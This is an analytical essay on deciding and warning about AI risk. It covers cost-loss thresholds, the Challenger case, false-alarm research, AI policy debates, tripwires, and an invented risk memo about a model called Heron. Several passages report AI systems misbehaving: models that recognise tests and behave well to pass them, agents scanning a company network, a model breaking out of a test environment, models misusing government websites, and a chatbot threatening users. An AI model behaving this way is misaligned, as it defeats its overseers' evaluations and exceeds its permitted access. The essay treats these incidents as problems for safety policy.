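Suppose an AI company suspects that a new model has a dangerous ability. Delaying the release to remove it would cost $50 million. If the danger is real and the company does nothing, the damage will come to $5 billion. (These figures, and the others in this example, are invented.)

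1. Releasing the model now has an expected loss of p × $5 billion, where p is the chance that the danger is real.
2. Delaying costs $50 million whether or not the danger is real.
3. Delaying is cheaper when p × $5 billion is more than $50 million, which happens when p is above 1%.

In general, it makes sense to act when the chance of harm is greater than the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would avoid. If a delay costs $50 million and would prevent $5 billion in damage, that threshold is 1%. If the delay would prevent the damage only half the time, it avoids $2.5 billion on average, and the threshold rises to 2%.

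A company that follows this rule will often delay models that turn out to be harmless. If it delays 20 models that each have a 5% chance of being dangerous, about 19 of the delays will prove unnecessary. It will have spent $1 billion to avoid one loss of $5 billion.

The threshold depends on which costs are counted. If the model would have saved hospitals $200 million during the delay, the total cost of delaying is $250 million and the threshold is 5%. The threshold also depends on who pays for the damage. A company that would have to cover only $500 million of it has a threshold of 10%, so if the chance of harm is between 1% and 10%, releasing the model is good for the company but bad for everyone else. This is a reason to make companies liable for more of the damage, or to give someone else a say in the release.

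Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's fable. Answering an alarm costs six villagers an hour's work each at $10 an hour, or $60 in total, and a wolf that eats three sheep costs them $600. The boy should shout whenever he thinks there is at least a 10% chance of a wolf. As many as 90% of his alarms could then be false, but the villagers in the fable gave up on him after two or three false alarms.

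### When a better test is worth waiting for

The company could also test the model before deciding. Suppose the model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, and a $5 million test catches 80% of dangerous models and falsely flags 10% of harmless ones. The earlier example about noise used the same rates.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Release now | $100 million |
| Delay and fix now | $50 million |
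| Test first, and fix only if there is an alarm | About $31 million |

The last figure is the sum of $5 million for the test, $5.7 million for the 11.4% chance that an alarm leads to the fix, and $20 million for the 0.4% chance of missing a real danger.

Now suppose that half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, so it catches only 40% of them. A clean result would then leave a 1.3% chance of danger, which is still above the 1% threshold. The company should delay whatever the result, so testing would waste the $5 million. A test is worth waiting for only if a possible result would change the decision and the test costs less than it saves. The calculation also assumes that nobody can use the model during testing. If it is already on sale, the risk continues until testing ends.

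### Where the rule breaks down

The rule requires a probability, but experts who disagree about it can still use the rule if all their estimates fall on the same side of the threshold. If the estimates range from 3% to 20%, the company should delay. If they range from 0.1% to 10%, the rule doesn't settle the question. The company still has to choose, and releasing the model amounts to betting that the lower estimates are right, but it may be able to find a cheaper precaution. If limiting the model to vetted customers for a month costs $5 million and works as well as a delay, it is worth doing if the probability is above 0.1%. Roughly the same reasoning supports the safeguards that companies turned on in 2025 without proof that their models needed them.

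*Predictability and economic value* acknowledges that the rule also assumes people can put a number on the harm and care only about their average long-run losses. Neither assumption suits a harm that nobody can undo. A company can reverse a decision to delay a model's release, but not a decision to publish its weights.

Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, shows that forecasters may need to warn more readily when they want to limit the worst losses rather than the average loss. In his example, a hazard strikes on one day in 30 on average, and guarding against it costs a tenth of the damage it would do. A forecaster should accept false alarms on 8% of the harmless days to minimize the average loss, but on 23% to limit the losses in the worst months. However, people who fear inflated dangers could cite his finding that, as a hazard becomes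 extremely rare, warnings save money on average only if forecasters issue them much less often than the hazard occurs.

The rule is hardest to apply to tiny chances of enormous losses. If the possible loss is $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, a delay costing $50 million is worthwhile if it removes a one-in-two-million chance of that loss. Nobody can tell whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a million or one in ten million. The delay may also carry a tiny chance of disaster, for instance if the model would have helped to stop a pandemic. With stakes this high on both sides, the rule can justify almost any decision, so it is reasonable to demand some evidence about the specific danger before giving such numbers any weight.

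### The "one percent doctrine"

The journalist Ron Suskind gave the name "the one percent doctrine" to a view he attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney after the attacks of September 2001. Cheney reportedly said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain.

Under the cost-loss rule, a 1% chance of losing $5 billion justifies spending up to $50 million to prevent the loss. Treating the loss as certain, as the one percent doctrine does, would justify spending up to $5 billion, which is a hundred times too much. The doctrine also leaves out the dangers of the response. There was surely more than a 1% chance that invading Iraq would go badly, so a consistent believer in the doctrine would have had to treat that as certain too.

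A government that thinks a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous can sensibly pay for tests and monitoring. It would need much better evidence to ban the model permanently, or to threaten a country that was building a similar one.

### The night before Challenger

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, had good reasons to oppose the launch of Challenger but presented them badly. When a booster ignited, its joints flexed, and the rubber O-rings that sealed them had to spring back almost instantly to keep hot gas inside. In a laboratory test at 75°F, a squeezed ring took 2.4 seconds to regain contact with the metal. At 50°F, it had not done so after ten minutes. On the coldest previous launch, at 53°F, more soot had leaked past a seal than on any other. The engineers expected the rings to be below 30°F on the morning of the launch.

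The engineers had a few hours to prepare 13 charts, and none compared temperature with damage for every flight. The chart of O-ring temperatures listed only two past flights with leaks, at 53°F and 75°F, so NASA's managers could fairly reply that the rings had leaked in warm weather too. The engineers had left out the flights with no damage, and including them would have made their case much stronger. All four launches below 65°F had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold launches would be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later objected to criticism of the charts, saying that the engineers did not have all the temperature data that night.

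Thiokol first recommended not launching the space shuttle Challenger below 53°F. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, testified to the presidential commission on the accident that NASA asked for a reassessment and more data. Thiokol's staff left the call to confer and came back half an hour later. They said the evidence on temperature was "inconclusive" and they therefore recommended a launch. The commission's chairman, William Rogers, asked what "inconclusive" meant, since the company had just advised the opposite.

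A contractor normally had to show that its rocket was ready to fly, but Boisjoly testified that this time the engineers had to prove that it wasn't. They couldn't, and nobody could have proved that it was safe either, so the side that had to supply the proof was going to lose the argument.

The cost-loss rule would have required much less of them. Suppose that waiting a few days for warmer weather cost $2 million and that losing the shuttle cost $4 billion, not counting the seven lives. Waiting would have been worthwhile if the cold added more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of disaster. The shuttle had hundreds of parts whose failure could destroy it, and it might never have flown if managers had stopped for every doubt of that size. But this doubt concerned temperatures far below any the boosters had flown in, and NASA could have removed it by waiting.

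The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found it "highly unlikely" that the senior officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed the common conclusion that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly taken a reckless risk. In her 1996 book, which Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses, she argued that the managers had mostly followed the rules. Damaged O-rings had alarmed people at first, but after several safe returns, engineers and managers came to consider the damage an acceptable risk, a process Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance". Engineers at NASA were also expected to support their arguments with numbers, so a feeling that cold was bad did not count.

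Vaughan's account is more worrying, because replacing a few reckless managers wouldn't solve the problem. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 supports her account, since NASA had again grown used to a kind of damage, this time from falling foam. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI in June 2026, when staff who saw agents scanning the company's network decided this was ordinary behaviour in a hacking test.

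### What false alarms cost

A decision-maker who acts at a 1% chance will cause many false alarms. If people then stop listening, it may be better to warn less often. Roulston and Smith added this to their model by assuming that people respond less as false alarms become more common. In one version, the best threshold for warning was about 58%, even when responding cost almost nothing. This is close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office was using for early warnings of severe weather. But for rare events and very impatient users, raising the threshold reduced losses by less than 5%.

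LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested this idea on students who had to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 and an untreated frost cost $5,000, so it made sense to salt at a 20% chance of frost or more. A computer advised each student, using different thresholds for different groups. Some students also saw the probability of frost. They rated their trust from 1 to 6.

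| Computer advised salting at | False alarms, as a share of advice to salt | Trust with advice only | Trust with advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 64% | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.57 | 2.94 |

Trust was lower where false alarms were more common. From the bottom row to the top, trust fell by about 0.3 points for students who saw only the advice and by about 0.6 points for those who also saw the probability. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly improve decisions or willingness to follow the advice, but adding the probability improved both. At the 20% threshold, the probability cut the average avoidable loss from about $130 to $71 per decision.

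The false alarm rates in this experiment ranged only from 53% to 68%, but warning of every AI danger with a probability above 1% could produce a rate well over 90%. Stating a probability can also discourage action. In a related experiment, students who saw a 17% to 23% chance of frost, just high enough to justify salting, salted less often than those who saw only a temperature forecast. A minister who reads "2%" may decide not to act unless the warning explains that 1% is enough to justify acting.

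Colour codes convey risk less well than percentages. In *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment*, Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues had 489 students decide when to shelter from simulated tornadoes. Students who saw percentages understood and trusted the forecasts most, and made the best decisions. Those who saw colour codes trusted the forecasts least and tended to confuse a tornado's likelihood with its severity.

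Studies of real tornado warnings differ on how much false alarms matter. Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared American regions from 1986 to 2004. Where false alarms were one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) more common, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people, other things being equal. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed people within a month of a warning. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter, although most thought false alarms were rare. The researchers urge caution about this result.

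*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that people who thought National Weather Service warnings were inaccurate trusted the agency less and were less likely to say they would respond. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no link between a county's actual false alarm rate and how people in the southeastern United States responded. It suggests that fears of a complacent public "may be overblown". Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) concludes that false alarms generally don't stop people responding, as long as they understand the basis for the warning.

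These studies suggest that false alarms do some harm, but less than the fable implies. Ministers may be less forgiving than the public. Someone in Oklahoma hears many tornado warnings and learns within the hour whether each was right. A minister may hear only two or three serious warnings about AI, so one mistake could matter a lot, as it did for Elazar in 1973.

### Evidence and AI policy

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI. He said the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

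Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding strong evidence before acting can make that evidence harder to get. AI companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to release. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and many have worked for or received money from these companies. Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence with the delaying tactics of the tobacco and oil industries.

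That comparison is only partly fair. By the mid-1960s, scientists had good evidence that smoking killed people, and tobacco companies were denying it. People who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe are often right that evidence is missing. The distinction Casper and colleagues draw between two types of regulation is more useful. Substantive rules, such as a ban on a food ingredient, limit what companies may do. Process rules, such as nutrition labeling requirements, govern how they do it. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, which produce evidence.

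They list 15 such measures, including registering models, reporting risk assessments and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine, and Britain and the United States one each. They call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible". That is too dismissive, since outside audits can be expensive for a small company. But the cost-loss rule supports their general point, because a cheap measure is worth taking at a much lower chance of harm than an expensive one.

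Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in 2024 that "highly committal" policies should require strong evidence of risk. Casper and colleagues say that five of the 17 had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. Such ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, but not to reject it. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani and a larger group argued that policy should also help generate evidence.

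The two camps disagree less than they seem to. After his veto, Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). It says that evidence should include predictions, simulations, historical cases and adversarial testing, as well as harms that have already happened. It recommends "trust but verify", which in practice means publishing more information, letting outsiders test models, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. Casper and colleagues want nearly all of these measures too. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, consists mostly of process rules.

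Some sceptics think decision-makers should be surer before they act. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, thinks governments should not create new rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the risk from existing computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their book *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI aren't meaningful, because there is no past data to check them against. They worry that policymakers will act on speculation.

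The best argument for waiting is that bad rules are hard to remove. A government that restricts models with published weights because of a danger that never appears could hold back research for years, and nobody could measure what was lost. A legislature can reduce this risk by giving a rule an expiry date, so that it lapses unless the evidence has improved. But waiting until the marginal risk is clear would also delay the reporting rules that could help clarify it.

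### Deciding in advance

A tripwire lets people decide what evidence is enough before they have a launch date to meet. Suppose NASA had agreed in 1985 not to launch a shuttle in colder conditions than any previous flight unless the contractor showed that the launch was safe. NASA would then have had to postpone the Challenger launch in January 1986, because the evidence about the cold was inconclusive.

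The cost-loss rule can help set tripwires. In the earlier example, one alarm meant a 14% chance that a model was dangerous, and two independent alarms meant 57%. If the possible loss is $5 billion, a $50 million delay is worthwhile after one alarm. An indefinite ban that costs $1 billion has a threshold of 20%, so it is justified only after two alarms. The company could write down both responses before testing begins, along with who has to act, how quickly, and what happens if a test is inconclusive.

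A company that sets its own tripwires can also move them. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for instance, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Danger can also increase in many small steps, none large enough to trigger a response. And a tripwire based on a test is useless if the model recognises the test. A tripwire is more convincing if an outsider checks whether the company has crossed it, and if the company must publicly explain any change to it.

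### Waiting for a persuasive disaster

Some people hope that a minor AI disaster, or "warning shot", will persuade governments where analysis has failed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt development of the most advanced AI, advise against relying on one. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a clear warning may never come, because an AI able to overpower humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first. It adds that a disaster caused by a weaker AI might teach the wrong lesson. For example, if terrorists used AI to make a virus, companies could say this proved the need for better AI to defend against viruses.

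Their example is COVID-19. Some scientists suspected it had escaped from a laboratory, yet governments did not ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. They also point out that the United States responded to the September 2001 attacks partly by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to. Their claim about what a superintelligent AI would do is speculative, but it isn't needed to support their point that governments tend to adopt plans that already exist after a shock.

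*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, written in August 2026, asks why the Hugging Face break-in got so much attention when earlier incidents had not. In November 2025 Anthropic had reported that a Chinese state group used its Claude model to automate 80% to 90% of the work in several hacking operations. Congress responded with a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. Between December and February, an attacker using Claude and ChatGPT broke into nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. The breach drew little reaction abroad. In April Anthropic disclosed deep inside a 244-page system card that its Mythos model had broken out of a test environment.

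The essay suggests that the July incident stood out partly because it was a good story and the companies stressed that it mattered. That is plausible, but the incident was also more serious. OpenAI's model had found and used a previously unknown software flaw, and Anthropic soon disclosed three break-ins by its own models. One case can't show how much the presentation mattered.

The first political responses came on 3 August, when the leaders of a cybersecurity subcommittee in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing and 15 Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its data. The federal order to report incidents followed in October, though its immediate cause was that Anthropic's models had misused government websites. By December, six companies had signed the White House accord. The European Union's new enforcement powers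 also took effect in August, but legislators had set that date two years earlier.

The American changes are nearly all process rules or voluntary promises, and they closely follow what went wrong in the summer.

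## What does a well-made warning look like?

Suppose an AI company plans to release a model called Heron in a week. Its evaluators suspect that Heron could carry out damaging cyberattacks without human help, but their evidence is mixed. (The company, the model and every figure in this case are invented.) A warning in the usual style might read:

> Heron's cyber capabilities have advanced significantly. We have no definitive evidence that it could conduct severe attacks autonomously, but we cannot rule this out. We recommend proceeding with caution and continuing to monitor the situation.

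All of this is true, but a chief executive could read it and still release Heron on schedule with a clear conscience. "Cannot rule this out" might mean a 1% chance or a 60% chance, and "appropriate caution" might mean emailing the staff or cancelling the release. No result could show that the warning was wrong, which protects the writer. ODNI tells American intelligence analysts not to "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong".

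### A one-page warning to a chief executive

> **To the chief executive, from the head of evaluations, 11 January**
>
> **Judgement:** Heron probably cannot shut down a well-defended company's network by itself, but the chance that it can is high enough to justify delaying its release.
>
> **Likelihood:** 30% (unlikely). Our five evaluators' estimates ran from 10% to 50%. In October we put the chance for our previous model at 3%.
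>
> **Confidence:** Low, because we have had only two weeks and few of our tests included people defending the network. We also assume that our practice networks are about as hard to attack as real ones. If real ones are harder, 30% is too high.
>
> **Evidence for:** Heron took over 7 of 10 undefended practice networks without help. Our previous model took over 2. Heron also got into a defended network once in 12 attempts.
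>
> **Evidence against:** The defenders removed Heron that time before it did any damage, and the other 11 attempts failed. An outside security firm gave Heron 6 attempts on a copy of a bank's network, and all of them failed.
>
> **Gaps in testing:** We have not tested attacks lasting more than a day, several copies of Heron working together, or attacks on industrial equipment. In a third of the attempts Heron mentioned that it might be in a test, so it may behave differently outside one.
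>
> **Strongest dissent:** One evaluator puts the chance at 10% and thinks Heron had seen similar practice networks in training. Even at 10%, the delay would be worth its cost.
>
> **What would change our minds:** From 18 January we will give Heron 20 attempts, of up to three days each, on new networks with defenders. If it shuts down at least two, our estimate will rise to about 77% and we will recommend stronger safeguards before release. If not, it will fall to about 9% and we will recommend release. You will have the result by 5 February.
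>
> **Decision needed by 14 January:** We recommend moving the release from 18 January to 8 February. The delay and the tests will cost about $12 million. If Heron has this ability, they will prevent about $240 million of damage on average, so they are worth the money at any chance above 5%. Releasing Heron on time to 50 vetted customers instead would cost $4 million but leave more risk.

The 77% and 9% come from Bayes' rule. The evaluators think the new test would detect the ability 80% of the time if Heron has it, and give a false alarm 10% of the time if it doesn't. In 100 such cases, 30 models would have the ability, and the test would flag 24 of them along with 7 of the 70 that lack it. So 24 of the 31 flagged models (77%) would have the ability, as would 6 of the 69 that passed (9%). That 9% is still above the 5% at which the delay pays for itself, but by then the delay will have served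 its purpose, and stronger safeguards would cost far more than $12 million.

### Where the parts of the memo come from

Much of the memo follows the American standards for intelligence analysis. The National Intelligence University traces them to a 2004 law passed after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken Iraq estimate. ODNI requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine rules of craft. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, weigh alternative explanations, address the reader's needs, argue clearly with the main message first, explain any change from earlier judgements, be as accurate as they can, and use visuals where they help.

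Some of these rules are easy to forget, such as the one that requires analysts to state any assumption their argument depends on and explain what follows if it is wrong. The memo does this for the practice networks. It includes October's 3% because of the rule about changes, since a tenfold rise in three months is important in itself. The rules come mostly from past failures, and an analyst could follow all nine and still be wrong.

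The line about what the evaluators did not test has some experimental support. In research described in INSEAD Knowledge's *How managers can curb overconfidence*, people thought about what they didn't know before answering general knowledge questions. Doing so lowered their confidence on subjects where they had been overconfident, without making them too cautious elsewhere. The other parts of the memo rest on findings from earlier sections.

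| Part of the memo | The finding behind it |
|---|---|
| Judgement first | Treverton and Miles found that many officials had been too busy to deal with the 1990 Yugoslavia estimate |
| A number beside the word | Wintle and colleagues found that readers understood the official terms much better this way |
| The range of estimates | Kent's board approved "serious possibility" while its members had odds from 20% to 80% in mind |
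| Confidence, with its reason | Friedman and Zeckhauser found officials most willing to wait when more work could change the estimate substantially |
| Evidence on both sides | The Senate committee found that the 2002 Iraq estimate had overstated what analysts knew |
| Dissent on the same page | One objection to the Iraq estimate ended up some 60 pages from the passage it disputed |
| What would change the judgement | Jervis found that analysts had fitted the Shah's restraint to what they already believed about Iran |
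| A decision and its cost | Readers of the Yugoslavia estimate complained that it gave them nothing to act on |

The word "unlikely" is correct for 30% on both the American and the British scale, but by itself it would suggest to readers that they can ignore the risk. The number and the 5% threshold prevent that. They also help a sceptical executive, who can dispute either figure but could not dispute "cannot rule out".

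### Do structured techniques help?

Intelligence agencies teach methods meant to stop analysts from settling on an explanation too early. American law has required such methods since 2004, but *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) found that the agencies had made little effort to check whether the methods work. In a small sample of intelligence reports, the minority that used them covered a broader range of outcomes than the rest. That is encouraging, but more careful analysts may simply be more likely to use the methods.

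The best-known method is the analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst draws a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, marks where each piece of evidence conflicts with each explanation, and favours the explanation with the fewest conflicts. For Heron, the explanations might be that it has the ability, that it had memorised similar networks, or that it recognised the tests and held back.

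The scoring is flawed because it ignores supporting evidence. Suppose four pieces of evidence fit an explanation very well and one conflicts with it strongly. A rival explanation that fits almost none of the evidence, but conflicts only slightly with one piece, will score better. The method also doesn't make analysts consider base rates.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested the method with 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom had just learned it. The analysts judged which of four tribes a detained man belonged to, using the size of each tribe and 12 clues. Those trained in the method skipped some of its steps, and there were signs that it made their judgements less consistent and less accurate. Their probabilities for the four tribes, which should have added up to 100%, added up to 177% on average, compared with 154% for the untrained analysts, though that difference could be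 chance. The trained analysts were much better at spotting which clues were useful, but this did not make their probabilities more accurate. Across the six experiments that have tested the method, it has shown little or no overall benefit.

Simple arithmetic helped more. Adjusting each analyst's answers to add up to 100% cut the average error by 35%. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%, and most of the gain from averaging came from the first two or three people. Heron's evaluators would therefore do better to combine separate written estimates than to fill in a large table together, though the table might still help them list explanations they had missed.

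Devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the group's view whether or not they believe it, has mixed results. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups that used another form of structured debate, but took longer to plan. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that real dissent improved people's thinking more than role-played dissent did. Charlan Nemeth explained in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that people can't properly argue with someone who is pretending. The memo therefore reports an evaluator who really believes the chance is 10%. If all five had agreed, the company could have looked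 for an outsider who disagreed.

In a premortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and write down why. Heron's evaluators might imagine that it is July and criminals have used the model to shut down a port. Collins shows in *The premortem* that the evidence for this technique is thin. Its advocates often cite a 1989 experiment as proof that imagining failure makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for an outcome. But the experiment found that people gave about 30% more reasons, and nobody checked whether the reasons were good.

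Later tests give the premortem some support. In a study of 101 programme managers and engineers, teams that used it identified more risks that were both original and plausible than teams that brainstormed. *Improving Planning* reports that 52 US Army cadets made fewer fouls in field exercises when they used it. But in a second experiment, with 72 people and an engineering task, the premortem and simply imagining the worst case did not differ significantly in the number of reasons or solutions they produced.

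In experiments with 2,345 people predicting sports results or pursuing personal goals, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (*Problems with Premortems*, 2021) found that the premortem reduced overconfidence. But people also blamed their imagined failures more on bad luck and other things they couldn't control, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

A premortem takes an hour and may add something useful to the list of what nobody has tested, so it is probably worth doing. It shouldn't raise the 30% by itself, because a vivid story about a port is not evidence about Heron. Evaluators could balance it by also imagining that the delay proved pointless and explaining why. They could choose which doubts to investigate first as Barrett and colleagues suggest, by ranking them on how much they would change the conclusion, how likely they are to be right and how much work they would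 take to resolve.

### What changes for a minister

A minister can't move Heron's release date with a signature, and has no reason to care about the company's $12 million. The warning should ask for something that the minister can do, and should explain the harm in terms of public services. It might begin like this:

> There is about a 30% chance (unlikely) that an AI model due for release on 8 February can shut down a well-defended company's network without human help. Our confidence is low, and one of our five evaluators puts the chance at 10%. We ask you to decide by 15 January whether government testers should join our final tests, and whether to brief the operators of essential services confidentially. This would occupy about ten officials for three weeks. We will send you the result on 5 February. We built this model and intend to sell it, so you may want your own testers to check our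 evidence.

The minister's version has the same likelihood, confidence and dissent as the executive's. If the company told its chief executive the likelihood was 30% and told the minister there was "a serious risk", one of them would get a distorted picture. Most of the test scores can move to a second page, which the minister's advisers will read.

Accounts of briefing politicians on AI give some idea of how such a message is received, though they report experience, not experiments. The fullest is *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, a British campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligent AI. It describes meetings with members of the British and devolved parliaments between late 2024 and May 2025. About 80% to 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. A member of the House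 of Commons typically had three to five staff, who were mostly busy with constituents' problems.

When asked, about one in three of the lawmakers publicly supported the campaign, which meant acknowledging concern that AI could cause human extinction. People had told ControlAI at the outset that no lawmaker would endorse such strong wording. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza) counts 125 supporters by May 2026 and estimates that about half of the lawmakers who were not already supporters when they met ControlAI later signed. Its two writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest.

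These figures show that a small team can get busy politicians to listen and make a public commitment, but not that the briefings improved anyone's judgement. Lawmakers who agree to a meeting may already be sympathetic, there was no comparison group, and people can sign a statement without any estimate of how likely the danger is. ControlAI's pitch also relies heavily on a list of famous scientists and executives who share its concern. That helps a stranger get a hearing, but an evaluator who has test results should lead with them.

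Some of the practical advice also applies here. García Martínez found that lawmakers want a message they can repeat in their own words, since constituents and colleagues will ask them about it. Unstated assumptions can also lead a lawmaker to dismiss a warning. One lawmaker, told about the risks, replied that a company's board would stop any unacceptable system, because "that is what boards are for". A minister who believes this will see no reason to act on the Heron warning, so the person delivering it should ask what the minister expects the company to do.

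Politicians who accept that AI is dangerous may still want specifics. Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress, said he was "freaked out" by advanced AI and called for regulation. A year later, he told Politico that fear was not enough to legislate on and that he needed to know "what is the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop" (*In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*).

### Trials of risk messages

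In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested related messages on the public. They had people write a story with an AI system about their own lives as if some distant risk had come true. In one experiment, 894 people took part and the risk was cyberattacks on satellites. Compared with reading an ordinary short scenario, writing the story made the risk feel closer and raised support for policies against it by 0.54 standard deviations, enough to move an average person past about 70% of those who read the scenario. In a similar experiment on science funding, the effect on policy views was much smaller, at 0.16 standard deviations.

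Personal stories can therefore change minds, at least for a while, but they would presumably work as well for an imaginary danger as for a real one. People who worry about inflated warnings have good reason to object if a company sends a minister a story about the minister's own family during a blackout. A warning can fairly include a short example of the harm if it states the likelihood right beside it.

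At Harvard University, organisers surveyed the audience before and after a talk and discussion about whether AI threatens human existence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, assuming companies develop advanced AI unimpeded. People who knew least about the subject changed their minds most. The audience had chosen to come and there was no control group, so the result may not apply to officials. It also doesn't show that 70% was a better estimate than 50%.

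Trials on officials are harder to find. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes relatively little research even on what political leaders think about AI, and cites only one earlier survey of American policymakers, which covered 690 local officials. Nobody seems to have tested a complete AI warning like the Heron memo on ministers or chief executives.

### After sending the warning

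The head of evaluations should check what the chief executive understood by asking what odds the executive would give, what result would change the plan and what happens next. Asking "Is that clear?" will usually get a yes. If the executive answers that Heron is "probably dangerous", the memo has failed to convey its main point, but there is still time to correct the misunderstanding. García Martínez warns that politicians are typically polite even when a meeting has gone badly, and judges meetings by what the politicians do afterwards.

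The evaluators should also record a forecast as a numerical probability so that somebody can score it. Without a number, scorers have to guess what probability the forecast meant. *Too soon to tell* (Mandel, 2019) discusses a study of American intelligence reports in which five outside analysts had to work out what probabilities the wording implied before anyone could measure the reports' accuracy.

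No test can show for certain whether Heron has the ability, so the evaluators should also predict the test result. They expected the test to flag 31 models in 100, so their forecast is a 31% chance that Heron shuts down at least two of the 20 networks by 5 February. If it shuts down none, their Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, is 0.31², or about 0.10. If it shuts down at least two, their score is 0.69², or about 0.48.

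A single score says very little, but after a year the evaluators might have five.

| Forecast | Chance given | Did it happen? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron shuts down at least two networks in the new test | 31% | No | 0.10 |
| A rival's model matches Heron's test scores by June | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Outsiders get round Heron's safeguards within a month | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Heron's successor doubles its score | 60% | No | 0.36 |
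| A vetted customer misuses Heron by July | 10% | No | 0.01 |

The average is 0.12, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. An alarmist who said 90% every time would have scored 0.49, and a sceptic who said 10% every time would have scored 0.33. Five forecasts are too few to show much, but after 50 the chief executive would have a good idea of how far to trust the team.

The forecast should be about the result of the test. If it were about whether criminals attack anyone with Heron, a warning that prevented the attacks would count as a false alarm. The evaluators should run the test on the version of Heron they warned about, even if engineers have since changed the model.

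### "Nobody will read it"

Even a good one-page warning may go unread because leaders are overwhelmed. Noveck (2025) testified that Americans send Congress more than 81 million messages a year, or about 400 a day for each member, while committees have roughly 40% fewer staff than in 1980.

The chief executive should therefore be able to decide from the top and bottom of the memo alone. The message could be just two sentences: "There is a 30% chance that Heron can shut down a well-defended network by itself. Please decide by Thursday whether to spend $12 million on a three-week delay to find out." This leaves out the low confidence and the dissent, so the evaluator should mention both in person and attach the full page. Meetings may also be easier to get than people expect. García Martínez reports that cold emails and repeated follow-ups led to meetings with more lawmakers than expected, and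 that many of them valued a 45-minute briefing because their staff had no time to research AI.

### Does asking for a decision make the analyst an advocate?

An evaluator who wants a delay may be tempted to raise a 30% estimate to 40%. ODNI forbids American intelligence analysts to let policy preferences influence their judgements, although it also tells them to address factors that affect opportunities for action. Van Heuven took a strict view of the separation between analysis and policy in 1990, when he defended the Yugoslavia estimate's lack of policy options.

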